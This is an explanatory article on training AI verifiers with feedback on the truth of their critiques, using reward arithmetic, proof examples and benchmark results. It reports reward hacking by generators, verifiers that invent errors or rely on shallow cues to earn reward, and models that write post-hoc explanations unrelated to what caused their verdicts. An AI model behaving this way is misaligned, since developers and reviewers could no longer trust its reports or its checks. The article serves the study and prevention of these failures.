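# Training verifiers with meta-verification feedback beyond correct/incorrect verdicts

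## What verifiers are and how they are trained

A verifier is a model that judges whether a piece of work is correct or good. The work may be a proof, a program, an exam answer or an image, and it usually comes from another model, called the generator. Most verifiers today are large language models that write out the faults they find and then give a judgment. Developers train them because people cannot read everything that generators produce and many kinds of work have no answer key.

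Verifiers are usually rewarded only for their final judgment, so training does not directly reward them for giving true reasons. Meta-verification checks whether the errors that the verifier names exist and whether they justify its judgment. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) turned the result of that check into a training reward.

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a user asks for a Python function that opens a file only if it is inside a directory called "/safedir". The generator's code only checks whether the file's path begins with that name, so it also accepts files in a directory whose name starts the same way. A verifier's *verdict* on this code is its final judgment: "correct" or "incorrect", a score, or, when it compares two answers, which one is better. Its *explanation*, which papers also call a critique,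 a rationale or a proof analysis, is the text that gives the reasons. An explanation may contain a *false alarm*, an error that the verifier reports but that is not in the work, such as a missing import when the import is there. The same explanation may also have a *missed error*, a real error that it doesn't mention, such as the faulty path check.

*Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (V, Rathee and Anand, 2025) separates discriminative verifiers, which output only a number, from generative ones, which write a critique. A discriminative verifier is a classifier with a small output layer that turns the work into a score. It takes little compute to run but tends to handle a narrow range of subjects. A generative verifier uses the language model's ability to reason in text, and a person can read the result. When its output serves as a reward for training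 other models, researchers call it a generative reward model. Meta-verification applies only to generative verifiers, since a score alone contains no claim about where the error is.

### Three uses

The most important use of a verifier is in training a generator. The generator writes an answer, the verifier scores it, and the score becomes the generator's reward. Any tendency in the verifier's scoring, good or bad, therefore shapes the generator.

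After training, a verifier can also pick the best of several answers that the generator writes to one question. Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) tested this on competition mathematics in *The Open Proof Corpus*, with former olympiad contestants as the final judges. Ordinary selection methods raised the share of correct proofs from 26% to 36%, and a method that ranked the candidates against one another reached 47%.

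The remaining use is revision, in which the generator receives the explanation and writes a new version. The evidence for this use is more mixed. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) had models revise their own summaries with and without a critique. Larger models revised better with critiques than without, but only when the experimenters sampled several critiques and kept the best one. Small models gained almost nothing from critiques. Sampling several revisions written without critiques and keeping the best looked at least as good for the same amount of compute.

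The verdict alone is enough for training and selection, but revising a piece of work or understanding why it failed requires the explanation.

### Where answer matching fails

The simplest way to grade a generator is with fixed rules instead of a verifier model. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes training a reasoning model this way. For mathematics, a program compares the final answer with the known one, and for code it runs the solution against test cases. During this training, the model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a high-school competition with numerical answers, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. There is a good argument for using a rule where a reliable one exists, because generators can learn to exploit learned reward models, a failure known as reward hacking. DeepSeek observed this in long training runs and kept such models out of the reasoning tasks.

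However, rules can reject a correct answer because of its wording. V and colleagues give the example of "2 hours" and "120 minutes", which a strict matcher treats as different answers. A model that compares meanings can fix this, but not the deeper problem that a correct answer can come from flawed reasoning. In *PRIME*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) had people annotate model responses to 2,500 science and engineering prompts, and found that 16.98% of the responses had a correct answer but a flawed derivation. A reward based only on matching answers treats all of these as correct. The size of the problem varies considerably between generators. When Dekoninck and colleagues required a valid proof as well as a correct answer, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell by 8% and o3's by almost 30%.

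Many tasks have no reference answer to match. A request to prove a theorem already states the conclusion, so a verifier has to check the steps. Proof assistants such as Lean can do this mechanically, but only after someone has written the proof in a formal language. Advertisements and short stories have no correct version either, though readers prefer some versions to others.

A developer could prompt an existing model to act as grader, but how well that works depends on the model, the material and the prompt. On the competition proofs of Dekoninck and colleagues, GPT-5 agreed with the human label 90.8% of the time, about as often as two human judges agreed with each other. *QEDBENCH* (2026), which covers university-level proofs, found model graders far too lenient: they tended not to give a zero to anything mathematically coherent, even when it had no bearing on the problem. *Can LLMs Reliably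 Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) reports a case in which the grade depended on the prompt. GPT-5 Mini graded one olympiad proof sixteen times under each of two prompts. A human had given the proof 1 point out of 7. Under the first prompt, the model's average grade was 2.94, and its typical explanation was that a key inequality lacked a clear derivation. Under the second, it gave the full 7 points every time, and its explanation described the same inequality as clear and valid.

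Training can improve verifiers. Dekoninck and colleagues trained a model with only 8 billion parameters on their human-graded proofs, and it reached 88.1% accuracy, close to GPT-5's.

### Reinforcement learning on a verifier

That training used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces outputs, receives a numerical reward for each, and changes so as to earn more. For a verifier, the raw material is a set of problems, each with a piece of work and a label from a human expert. The procedure then runs as follows:

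1. Show the verifier a problem and the work, and sample several outputs. Each output is an explanation followed by a verdict.
2. Give each output a reward. The plainest choice is the *verdict reward*, which Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, write as 1 if the verdict matches the human label and 0 if it does not.
3. Adjust the model's weights so that the better outputs become likelier and the worse ones less likely.
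4. Repeat with the next problem.

The third step needs a standard for "better". Most of the work on meta-verification takes it from Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. An older algorithm, PPO, trains an additional model, often as large as the first, to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO drops that model and compares each output with the others in its group. If a group of $G$ outputs earns rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, then output $i$ has the *advantage*

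$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

where "std" is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards spread. A positive advantage makes the output likelier and a negative one makes it less likely.

*DeepSeek-R1* uses groups of 16 outputs. If 12 verdicts in a group of that size are right and 4 are wrong, the mean reward is 0.75, each right output has an advantage of about +0.58, and each wrong one has an advantage of about −1.73. If only one verdict is right, its advantage is about +3.87, so training strongly reinforces a rare success on a hard case. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the verifier learns nothing from that problem.

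The full GRPO objective has two more terms. One limits how much a single update can gain from changing an output's probability, and the other penalizes drift from a reference copy of the model.

When an output receives a single reward at its end, GRPO gives the same advantage to every token (a word or fragment of a word) in that output. The sentences of the explanation therefore receive the same advantage as the verdict, regardless of their content.

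### Models that write critiques, 2022 to 2024

Work on explanations predates GRPO and began as an attempt to help human graders. Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to imitate human critiques of summaries. Human labelers who saw the model's critiques found about 50% more flaws. In summaries that other people had written to mislead, labelers found the planted flaw 45% of the time with the critiques and 27% without them. The same models also learned a "helpfulness" task, which was to judge whether a critique of an answer is valid and useful. This was an early form of meta-verification. The researchers used these judgments to sort critiques and pick the best ones for revision, but not to reward the critic.

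They also compared how well a model could tell that an answer was bad with how well it could explain why. They found no clear sign that the gap between the two abilities closed as models grew. This suggests that a verifier may have reasons for a verdict that its explanation leaves out.

OpenAI's next critic, CriticGPT, did learn from feedback on its critiques. McAleese and colleagues paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and describe each one. The contractors then rated critiques of the altered code. The researchers trained a reward model to predict these ratings and used it to train the critic with reinforcement learning. On code with naturally occurring errors, raters preferred the models' critiques to human ones in 63% of cases, and the critics caught more bugs than paid reviewers.

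The critic models also invented more bugs. The chance of catching a bug rose with the number of claims in a critique, and models that made up bugs more often also caught more of the real ones. McAleese and colleagues compared this to the trade-off between precision (the share of reported problems that are real) and recall (the share of real problems that the critic reports). They built a search procedure that generates many critiques and picks one by its reward score plus a bonus for each passage it flags. A larger bonus makes critiques more thorough but also produces more false complaints. The researchers could not say which setting would be best for training a generator, because the experiment needed to find out was too expensive. A person working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and invented fewer.

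Precision and recall also became a way to grade critiques automatically. *The Critique of Critique* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2024) split each critique into its smallest separate claims. Precision is the share of those claims that are factual, so false alarms lower it. Recall is the share of claims in a reference critique that the critique also covers, so missed errors lower it. A critique with three true claims out of four, which covers two of five reference claims, has 75% precision and 40% recall. GPT-4 judged the individual claims about as accurately as a human annotator. It also wrote the reference critiques, so a critique lost no recall for missing an error that GPT-4 had overlooked too. The benchmark *CriticEval* (2024) listed "meta-feedback", or feedback on feedback, as a separate critique skill.

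By late 2024, researchers were using such judgments in training. In *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), one small model answered prompts, judged its own answers, and acted as a "meta-judge" that picked the more accurate of two judgments of the same answer. The preferred judgments became training examples for judging. Over four rounds, the model's win rate on a standard instruction-following test rose from 22.9% to 39.4%, compared with 35.5% for a version without the meta-judge. The meta-judge compared whole judgments and did not check each named fault separately.

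In *Training Language Models to Critique With Multi-agent Feedback*, Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to sort each criticism in a critique into one of seven quality categories, each with a severity score. They then trained a reward model on pairs of critiques, preferring the one with a much lower total score. Because GPT-4's sorting was unreliable, they kept only pairs in which the preferred critique also led to better revisions. Reinforcement learning on this signal added 6.3 points on one critique benchmark but only 0.51 on another.

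### Checking the judge and checking the solver

Meta-verification examines the text a verifier writes when it judges a solution. It is easily confused with process supervision, which also looks past the final result but examines the generator's solution. A reward model scores each step of that solution, and the generator learns from the scores.

| Method | Text under inspection | Question | Model that learns |
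|---|---|---|---|
| Final-answer matching | Generator's answer | Does it match the key? | Generator |
| Process supervision | Generator's steps | Is each step sound? | Generator |
| Verdict reward | Verifier's verdict | Does it match the human label? | Verifier |
| Meta-verification | Verifier's explanation | Are the named errors real, and do they justify the verdict? | Verifier |

In the *PRIME* experiments, Wang and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter generator, rewarding it only when its answer was right and its derivation was sound. It scored 7 to 9 percentage points higher on three mathematics tests than the same generator trained on answers alone. A verifier judged whether each derivation was sound, though nobody had trained the verifier's explanations. Across the verifiers the researchers compared, accuracy at judging derivations and answers together accounted for more than 92%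 of the variation in the generator's improvement.

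## How a reward for verdicts alone also pays for false explanations

Shao and colleagues began by training their proof verifier on verdicts alone. Experts scored each proof 1 if it was complete and rigorous, 0.5 if the logic was sound but had minor errors or omissions, and 0 if it was fundamentally flawed. If $s$ is the expert's score and $s'$ is the verifier's, the score reward is

$$R_{\text{score}} = 1 - |s' - s|$$

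The reward is 1 for an exact match, 0.5 for a miss by one level, and 0 for a miss by two. Training maximizes the average product of this reward and a format reward, which is 1 if the output contains a set phrase introducing the evaluation and a score in a marked box. The verifier therefore has to write an evaluation, but neither reward depends on whether it is true.

Verifiers for other kinds of work have the same problem. *OmniVerifier-M1* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a verifier that judges whether an image matches a prompt. The basic version earns a reward for a correct verdict and a format reward for reasoning before it answers. The paper warns that such a verifier can score well by guessing or following superficial patterns.

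### Two explanations of one flawed proof

Take the claim that the sum of two odd numbers is even, with this proof:

> Every odd number has the form 2k+1. So the sum of two odd numbers is (2k+1) + (2k+1) = 4k+2 = 2(2k+1), which is even.

The claim is true and the algebra is right, but the proof uses the same k for both numbers, so it only covers pairs of equal numbers, such as 3+3 but not 3+5. A correct proof would write the numbers as 2k+1 and 2m+1, which add up to 2(k+m+1). Suppose an expert scores the flawed proof 0 because it only proves a special case.

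Verifier A writes that the proof reuses k and scores the proof 0. Verifier B also scores it 0, but writes that 4k+2 is not always even. B's objection is wrong, and B misses the real error. Both verifiers receive the full reward of 1.

Verifier C identifies the real flaw, the repeated k, but wrongly treats it as minor and scores the proof 0.5. Its reward is 0.5, half the reward given for the invented flaw.

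Shao and colleagues identify this problem specifically in flawed proofs. Correct proofs leave less room for it, because a score of 1 normally comes without a list of errors. Similarly, Zhang and colleagues ask their verifier for an explanation only when its verdict is negative. The drawback is that when a verifier guesses "correct" and happens to be right, it lists no errors that anyone could check.

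### How many right verdicts are guesses

A simple model shows how common unsound right verdicts should be. Suppose a verifier truly detects whether the work is right with probability $a$, and then always gives the right verdict. Otherwise it guesses, and the guess is right with probability $g$. It is right for a good reason with probability $a$ and right by luck with probability $(1-a)g$. The share of right verdicts that have no sound basis is therefore

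$$\frac{(1-a)g}{a + (1-a)g}$$

If $a$ is 0.6 and the verdict is two-way, so that $g$ is 0.5, the verifier is right 80% of the time, and a quarter of those right verdicts are due to luck. If the task instead asks for a three-digit answer, with 1,000 possibilities, the share due to luck falls to about 0.07%.

| Chance of true detection | Two-way verdict | Three-level score | Three-digit answer |
|---|---|---|---|
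| 0.3 | 54% | 44% | 0.23% |
| 0.6 | 25% | 18% | 0.07% |
| 0.9 | 5% | 4% | 0.01% |

Answer matching works better for training solvers than for training judges because a solver that reaches the right number has usually done something right, while a judge can be right half the time without reading the work. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) make this argument about verifiers that choose the better of two answers in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*. They note that people who build mathematics datasets already guard against lucky answers by removing multiple-choice and true/false questions or rewriting them so that the solver has to fill in the answer. A comparison between two answers can't be rewritten this way, because it always has two possible outcomes. They found flawed critiques behind 20–30% of right choices, even in leading models, but very few right answers with invalid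 reasoning on a standard mathematics test.

The model is simplified. A verifier that hasn't found the flaw rarely guesses at random. If 80% of the proofs in a training set are flawed, always answering "incorrect" is right 80% of the time, and with $a$ at 0.6 the unsound share rises to 35%. Zhang and colleagues use equal numbers of true and false labels, which removes that shortcut, but a verifier can still be right half the time by guessing. The model also assumes that finding the flaw guarantees the right verdict, which was not true of verifier C.

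The model also overrates solvers, because a derivation can skip a step or rely on an unproved pattern and still reach the right answer. In the *PRIME* data, right answers with flawed derivations were far more common than random guessing would produce.

### What GRPO learns from a group of four

Suppose the verifier writes a group of four evaluations of the odd-number proof. One points out the repeated k and scores the proof 0. Two describe a flaw that doesn't exist and also score it 0. The last reports no flaw and scores it 1.

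Under the verdict reward, the four outputs receive rewards of 1, 1, 1 and 0. Three quarters of the verdicts are correct, as in the earlier group of 16, so each output with a correct verdict again has an advantage of +0.58 and the one with a wrong verdict has −1.73. We can then multiply each reward by an ideal explanation score, which is 1 if the explanation is sound and 0 otherwise.

| Output | Verdict reward | Advantage | With explanation score | Advantage |
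|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real flaw, right verdict | 1 | +0.58 | 1 | +1.73 |
| Invented flaw, right verdict | 1 | +0.58 | 0 | −0.58 |
| Another invented flaw, right verdict | 1 | +0.58 | 0 | −0.58 |
| No flaw found, wrong verdict | 0 | −1.73 | 0 | −0.58 |

Under the verdict reward alone, training makes the false sentence "4k+2 is not always even" more likely, by the same amount as the sentence about the repeated k. With the explanation score, training makes both invented flaws less likely.

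The explanation score also helps when every verdict is right, because the verifier then has nothing to learn from the verdict reward alone. If the fourth output had also invented a flaw, the rewards with the explanation score would still be 1, 0, 0 and 0.

Several groups have built versions of this reward that replace the ideal score with a model's imperfect judgment. Shao and colleagues multiply the verdict reward by a meta-verifier's score. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives a reward of 1 only if the verdict is right and the explanation passes a check.

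### Why verdict-only training can still improve reasoning

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) prove in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* that rewarding solvers only for right answers can also encourage correct reasoning. The same algebra applies to a verifier if its explanation takes the place of the reasoning and its verdict takes the place of the answer, so we can't conclude that verdict-only training teaches a verifier to invent flaws.

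Let $\alpha$ be the chance that an output with sound reasoning is right, and $\beta$ the chance that an output with unsound reasoning is right. If $p$ is the share of outputs with sound reasoning and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards, then in a large group the average advantages are

$$\text{sound: } \frac{(1-p)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma} \qquad \text{unsound: } \frac{-p(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}$$

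As long as $\alpha$ is larger than $\beta$, training favors sound reasoning on average. In the group of four, for example, the three outputs with unsound evaluations have an average advantage of −0.19 under the verdict reward, because the negative advantage of the wrong verdict is larger in size than the combined positive advantages of the two lucky ones.

In the guessing model, $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ is $g$, so the gap is $1-g$. With $a$ at 0.6, a two-way verdict gives sound outputs an average advantage of +0.50 and unsound ones −0.75, compared with +0.82 and −1.22 for a three-digit answer. Training a judge on verdicts therefore still favors sound outputs on average, but less strongly, and it reinforces every unsound output whose verdict is right by luck.

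Wen and colleagues also tested the idea on mathematics solvers. They counted a problem as solved only if at least one of several sampled solutions had both a right answer and sound reasoning. Another model judged the reasoning. By this measure, a model trained on answers alone beat its untrained base model at every number of samples they tried, up to 1,024.

The theorem offers little protection if an easy-to-spot cue predicts the label about as well as careful checking does, because $\beta$ is then close to $\alpha$ and training barely favors sound reasoning. If the cue predicts the label better, training favors the cue. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang and colleagues saw something similar when they trained verifiers to choose between two answers. Verdict rewards during training were nearly identical with and without an added reward for matching human reasons. Without the added reward,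 however, explanation quality fell steadily and ended about 24% lower. The verifier had stopped doing laborious checks and relied on easier cues that earned about as much reward. Its criticisms also became vaguer. For example, it would say that code "has a logical error" without saying where.

### Does anything but the verdict matter?

False explanations are harmless when the verdicts are right and only the verdicts are used, as in training a generator or picking the best of several answers. Two verifiers that give the same scores to the same work then have the same effect, whatever explanations they write. For example, verifier B ranks the flawed odd-number proof below a correct proof just as reliably as verifier A does.

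The reply fails once someone uses the explanation. If a generator revises its proof using B's complaint, it will rework the line about 4k+2, which was correct, and leave the repeated k in place. A human reviewer who checks the complaint will find that 4k+2 is always even and may then accept the proof, even though B was right to reject it.

Explanations also matter when developers use a verifier to label new training data. In Shao and colleagues' automatic labeling process, a low score counts only if further checks confirm the errors it is based on. B's evaluation would fail those checks, so its correct score of 0 would not count toward the label.

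It is harder to tell whether a verifier's explanations affect how accurate its verdicts are on new material. Two verifiers that agree on a benchmark may disagree elsewhere, and training a generator exposes a verifier to unfamiliar material because the generator keeps changing in response to the scores. Lai and colleagues compared two verifiers, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, whose accuracy differed by less than one percentage point on each of three benchmarks. When they used each verifier to train the same 8-billion-parameter generator, the rewards rose steadily in both runs. The generator trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on outside tests, but the one trained with RRM-32B got much worse. RRM-32B had also given unsound reasons for correct verdicts more often than Qwen3-14B had.

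That comparison can't isolate the effect of explanations, because the two verifiers differ in size and training. A better test in the same paper compares two verifiers trained from the same 8-billion-parameter model, one with the explanation check and one without. Their verdict accuracies were within 0.6 points of each other on all three benchmarks. The generator trained with the explanation-checked verifier averaged 59.7 across eight tests, while the generator trained with the other verifier averaged 57.6. The first generator scored higher on two tests of open-ended conversation but lower on one test of instruction following and one of multi-turn dialogue.

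The experiments in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* also suggest that explanations affect generalization. The 14-billion-parameter verifier trained with the explanation reward scored 79.1% on JudgeBench, a test of difficult judgments, while the verdict-only version scored 70.0%, even though their verdict rewards in training were nearly identical. By contrast, Shao and colleagues found no gain in verdict accuracy on held-out proofs from their dataset. Sound explanations may help mainly when the new work differs from the training data, but these experiments differ in too many other ways to confirm this.

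### True, justifying and causal explanations

So far, "sound" has covered two separate properties. An explanation is *true* if the errors it names are in the work, and it *justifies* the verdict if those errors are serious enough to support that verdict. In an example from Lai and colleagues, a user says that a presentation went terribly, and a verifier prefers the first of two replies because it has a bulleted list. The reply does have a list, so the explanation is true, but the list is a poor reason to prefer it. The reference explanation prefers the same reply because it is kind, while the other is cold and clinical.

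Even a true explanation may not state what caused the verdict. A verifier might score the odd-number proof 0 because the proof is short, and then look for a fault to report. If it finds the repeated k, its explanation is true and justifies the score, but doesn't describe how the verifier reached it.

| Explanation for scoring the proof 0 | True | Justifies the score | Caused the score | Passes ideal meta-verification |
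|---|---|---|---|---|
| "4k+2 is not always even" | No | No | Unknown | No |
| "The proof does not define 'even'" | Yes | No | Unknown | No |
| "Both numbers use the same k" | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "Both numbers use the same k", written after a score based on length | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

Meta-verification tests truth and justification but not cause. Its inputs, the work and the explanation, don't record how the verifier reached its verdict, so it can't distinguish the last two rows. Lai and colleagues instead check whether the explanation gives the same decisive reasons as a reference explanation. They acknowledge that this could reject a valid reason that the reference doesn't mention.

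Research has found this causal gap in language models. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) asked five small open models to compare pairs of summaries and explain their choices. In most tests, one language model had written both summaries as paraphrases of each other, so there was little difference to find. The researchers labeled one summary as coming from a language model and the other as coming from older software, then changed the labels. When the models saw swapped labels and then the true ones, they changed their verdicts in 76–85% of cases. The text of the summaries stayed the same, so it could not have caused the change.

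A stricter procedure, in which the judge wrote notes with quoted evidence and then scored from those notes alone, reduced these reversals to 5–22%. Labels had a less consistent effect in other conditions. With an ordinary prompt, swapping the labels alone barely moved verdicts toward the favored side. The study covers only summaries and reports no confidence intervals. Tapwal and colleagues add that a judge may give unfaithful explanations even if its answers don't change with the labels.

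*Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) studied models deciding whether to call a software tool. A probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, could sometimes predict the decision before the model had written any reasoning. Altering that activity reversed the decision in 7–79% of cases, depending on the model and the test, and the model often defended the new choice in its written reasoning.

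Meta-verification could catch some of these after-the-fact explanations. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) describes two kinds of explanation from models that researchers pushed toward a wrong answer. Some contain false premises, and others contain true premises that don't support the conclusion. A good meta-verifier should reject both. The behavior in *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) would be harder to catch, because the reasoning is often sound step by step even though the model's answer was fixed beforehand and doesn't depend on it.

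This work may not carry over to verifiers. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) warns that a probe may detect a word the model is about to write instead of a decision it has made. In its main experiments, a probe read the final answer no better than chance sixteen tokens before the model wrote it, but scored 0.857 one token before. This is less of a problem for probes that work before any reasoning begins. Verifiers that explain before giving a verdict may also decide partway through the explanation. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) found that such judges had already committed to a decision in their explanations, and the verdict only copied it.

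The cause of a verdict matters more for some uses than for others. A generator can use feedback about the repeated k to fix its proof, whatever caused the verifier to produce that feedback. But a verifier that actually scores by length will misjudge the next short, correct proof. A developer could test for this by changing the second k to m and updating only the algebra that depends on it. If the verifier still scores the proof 0, the repeated k probably didn't cause the original score.

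## How often verdicts are right for the wrong reasons

Several groups have measured how often language models reach a right verdict with a bad explanation. Most compared the model's explanation with reasons people had written for the same verdict. The results depend heavily on how they made that comparison and on whether the model was choosing between two answers or judging a single piece of work.

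### Choosing the better of two answers

Two of these studies used HelpSteer3, a dataset in which people compare two answers to the same request and explain which they prefer. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang and colleagues checked whether each model chose the same answer as the human annotators. Gemini 2.5 Pro then compared the model's critique with the human one, and critiques that were too dissimilar counted as flawed. By this measure, 26.10% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct choices came with flawed critiques, compared with 33.62% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's and 44.24% of those made by a 7-billion-parameter verifier from the RM-R1 family.

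Guessing would produce shares of about this size. The three models choose correctly on roughly 82%, 80% and 65% of HelpSteer3 comparisons. At those accuracies, the guessing model in the previous section predicts unsound shares of 22%, 24% and 54%.

However, a critique can differ from the human one and still be reasonable. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks what caused the French Revolution. One answer lists economic crisis, inequality, Enlightenment ideas and the cost of the American war, while the other mainly blames a weak king. The human reviewer preferred the list because the other answer was historically inaccurate. The model also chose the list, but the main reason in its critique was that the list covers several connected causes. The critique also described both answers as factually correct, which contradicts the human reviewer. The main reason is true and arguably a good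 one, but a critique that gave only that reason would still have differed from the human's.

The grading is also imperfect. Gemini 2.5 Pro graded its own critiques along with those of the other models. On 49 critiques that the researchers had labeled correct or incorrect, its similarity scores agreed with the labels 80–94% of the time, depending on the formula. If it mislabeled 8% of both sound and flawed critiques, a measured share of 26% would correspond to a true share of about 22%.

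In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang and colleagues compared the reasons one by one. They took 1,000 HelpSteer3 comparisons, 250 each from general conversation, code, science and mathematics, and multilingual tasks. GPT-5 split the human comments into separate points, and the researchers kept comparisons with three to seven points. Each tested model listed its five most important reasons and then gave a verdict. Another model, Qwen3 Plus, matched the two lists and gave each match a credit between 0 and 1. A reason could match only one human point, so a single broad complaint could not earn credit several times. If $S_k$ is the total credit in comparison $k$, $n_k$ is the number of human points and $N$ is the number of comparisons, the score is

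$$\text{rationale consistency} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac{S_k}{n_k}$$

In one comparison, a user wants advertisements of at most 100 characters for a product called "Tips", built around the idea of playing a game in advance to relieve stress. The human reviewers preferred response B and made four points:

- Response A never names the product.
- It uses hashtags, which don't suit an advertisement.
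- It goes over the character limit.
- Response B leaves out the idea of playing in advance.

OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both chose B. o3 made three of the four points and scored 0.75, while o3-mini scored 0. o3-mini praised B's emoji and its heading, which describes the ads as under 100 characters, but it didn't check the length of either response.

Across the whole benchmark, o3-mini's score was almost 50% lower than o3's, although the two models chose the right answer about equally often. Gemini 3 Flash also scored well below Gemini 3 Pro despite similar accuracy. The best of the 19 models scored only about 0.4.

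The paper calls right verdicts with wrong reasons "deceptive alignment". In AI safety, this term usually describes a model that behaves well during training to protect goals that its developers don't share. Here it covers reviews that are merely shallow, such as o3-mini's review of the advertisements. It implies no intent to deceive, and the experiments did not test for one.

The score measures the share of human points that a model found, and the average includes comparisons in which the model chose the wrong answer. The score does not measure whether the model's other reasons are true, so a score of 0.4 does not mean that 60% of its reasons are bad. For example, a model that makes two of four human points scores 0.5 whether its remaining three reasons are accurate or invented.

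Even a careful person might score well below 1, because the human list combines comments from several reviewers. In one comparison, about a user's claim that Margaret Thatcher hypnotized a minister, the combined list has three points. In the comments as the paper prints them, one of the three reviewers made only one of these points, that a response contains an unsourced claim. That reviewer would score about 0.33 against the combined list.

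The ranking of models is more reliable than the scores. Replacing Qwen3 Plus with DeepSeek-R1 as the matching model barely changed the scores. The models also ranked in a similar order on 207 creative-writing comparisons with different human annotators, with a rank correlation of 0.85.

### Rejecting flawed proofs

Mathematical proofs allow a firmer standard, because an expert can mark the step at which a proof fails. Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADVANCEDMATHBENCH*, collected 888 model-written proofs of problems at the undergraduate and doctoral qualifying-exam levels. For each flawed proof, experts marked the first fatal error and any minor errors before it, and gave their reasons. Eleven models then judged the proofs without seeing these annotations.

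A separate model, gpt-oss-120b, compared each judgment with the expert's annotation and gave it one of four scores. One proof in the set, for example, tries to show that a circle has the shortest perimeter for a given area. It finds that the circle is the only candidate for a minimum but never proves that a minimum exists, which is a fatal error. An earlier step also mixes up two sign conventions, which is minor. Under the scoring rules, possible reviews of this proof would score as follows:

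| Review of the circle proof | Score |
|---|---|
| Reports both errors and no others | 1 |
| Reports the missing existence proof but not the sign problem | 0.75 |
| Reports only the sign problem | 0.5 |
| Judges the proof correct | 0 |

Kong and colleagues report each model's accuracy on invalid proofs twice, once counting only the verdict and once using these scores. The difference averages 12.3 points across the eleven models. The table shows five of these models.

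| Model | Invalid proofs, verdict only | Invalid proofs, with explanation | Drop | Valid proofs, verdict only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5-xhigh | 73.3 | 55.1 | 18.2 | 78.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 70.6 | 55.8 | 14.8 | 78.1 |
| GLM-5.2 | 66.9 | 51.5 | 15.4 | 82.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 49.0 | 39.1 | 9.9 | 94.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 37.9 | 35.0 | 2.9 | 96.4 |
| Average of all eleven | 57.5 | 45.2 | 12.3 | 85.3 |

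A right rejection with a poor explanation still earns half credit, so the drop does not equal the share of verdicts that were right for the wrong reasons. GPT-5.5-xhigh kept an average of about 0.75 points per right rejection. It would get this average if it found the fatal error every time but always missed something minor, or if half of its explanations were perfect and half were poor. The share of its right rejections with poor explanations could therefore be anywhere from almost zero to about half. Similar arithmetic gives an upper limit of about 43% for the eleven models together and 15% for Claude Opus 4.8.

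Opus 4.8's drop was small, but it was not a good verifier because it accepted 62% of the invalid proofs. It rejected few proofs of any kind, but when it rejected an invalid one, it usually named the right error. GPT-5.5-xhigh rejected many more proofs, including 95 valid ones. In 94 of those cases it was too strict, for example by treating a conventional omission or a harmless choice of notation as a real error. If it makes the same complaints about invalid proofs, some of its rejections will be right by luck, which may explain part of its larger drop.

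The explanation check also removes GPT-5.5-xhigh's lead over DeepSeek-V4-Pro. On a measure that balances accuracy on valid and invalid proofs, GPT-5.5-xhigh leads by 76.0 to 74.1 when only verdicts count. When explanations count too, the models are effectively tied, with DeepSeek-V4-Pro at 65.1 and GPT-5.5-xhigh at 64.9.

The scoring has two gaps. First, a complaint counts as correct only if it names the same step and essentially the same problem as the expert, so a verifier that finds a real error the expert overlooked before the fatal one would lose credit as if it had raised a false alarm. The grading model agreed with human experts 96.7% of the time, which shows that it applies the annotations correctly but doesn't show that they are complete. Second, a verifier that accepts a valid proof gets full credit with no check on its explanation, so the scoring doesn't detect when it accepted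 the proof by luck.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), weaker models judged programs written by stronger ones, and hidden tests determined which programs were correct. Claude Opus then read samples of the judges' reasoning, looking for missing work rather than false claims. It labeled 30–75% of one small judge's correct rejections "lucky", meaning the judge had not done the work needed to justify them. The range covers four setups, some of which included a critique from another model.

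These percentages are rough because the samples were small and no human checked Claude's labels. Elasky and colleagues also describe a larger judge that rejected a correct program because of a list-indexing bug that a condition in the code actually prevents. If the program had failed for some other reason, that rejection would have been right by luck.

### How explanations change under verdict-only training

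The studies so far describe models at a single point in time. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang and colleagues also measured a verifier before and after training on verdicts alone. Its rationale consistency fell from 0.2505 to 0.2108 on HelpSteer3 (a relative decline of about 16%) and from 0.2385 to 0.1677 on creative writing (about 30%). The decline did not show in its verdict reward, as the previous section described.

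DeepSeek-R1 then looked for seven kinds of flaw in each of the verifier's reasons. One-sided praise, which credits one answer without comparing it with the other, changed the most, rising from 17.76% of reasons to 61.97%. Reasons that dealt only with style and claims that nobody could check against the two answers also became more common. When training included an explanation reward, one-sided praise almost disappeared.

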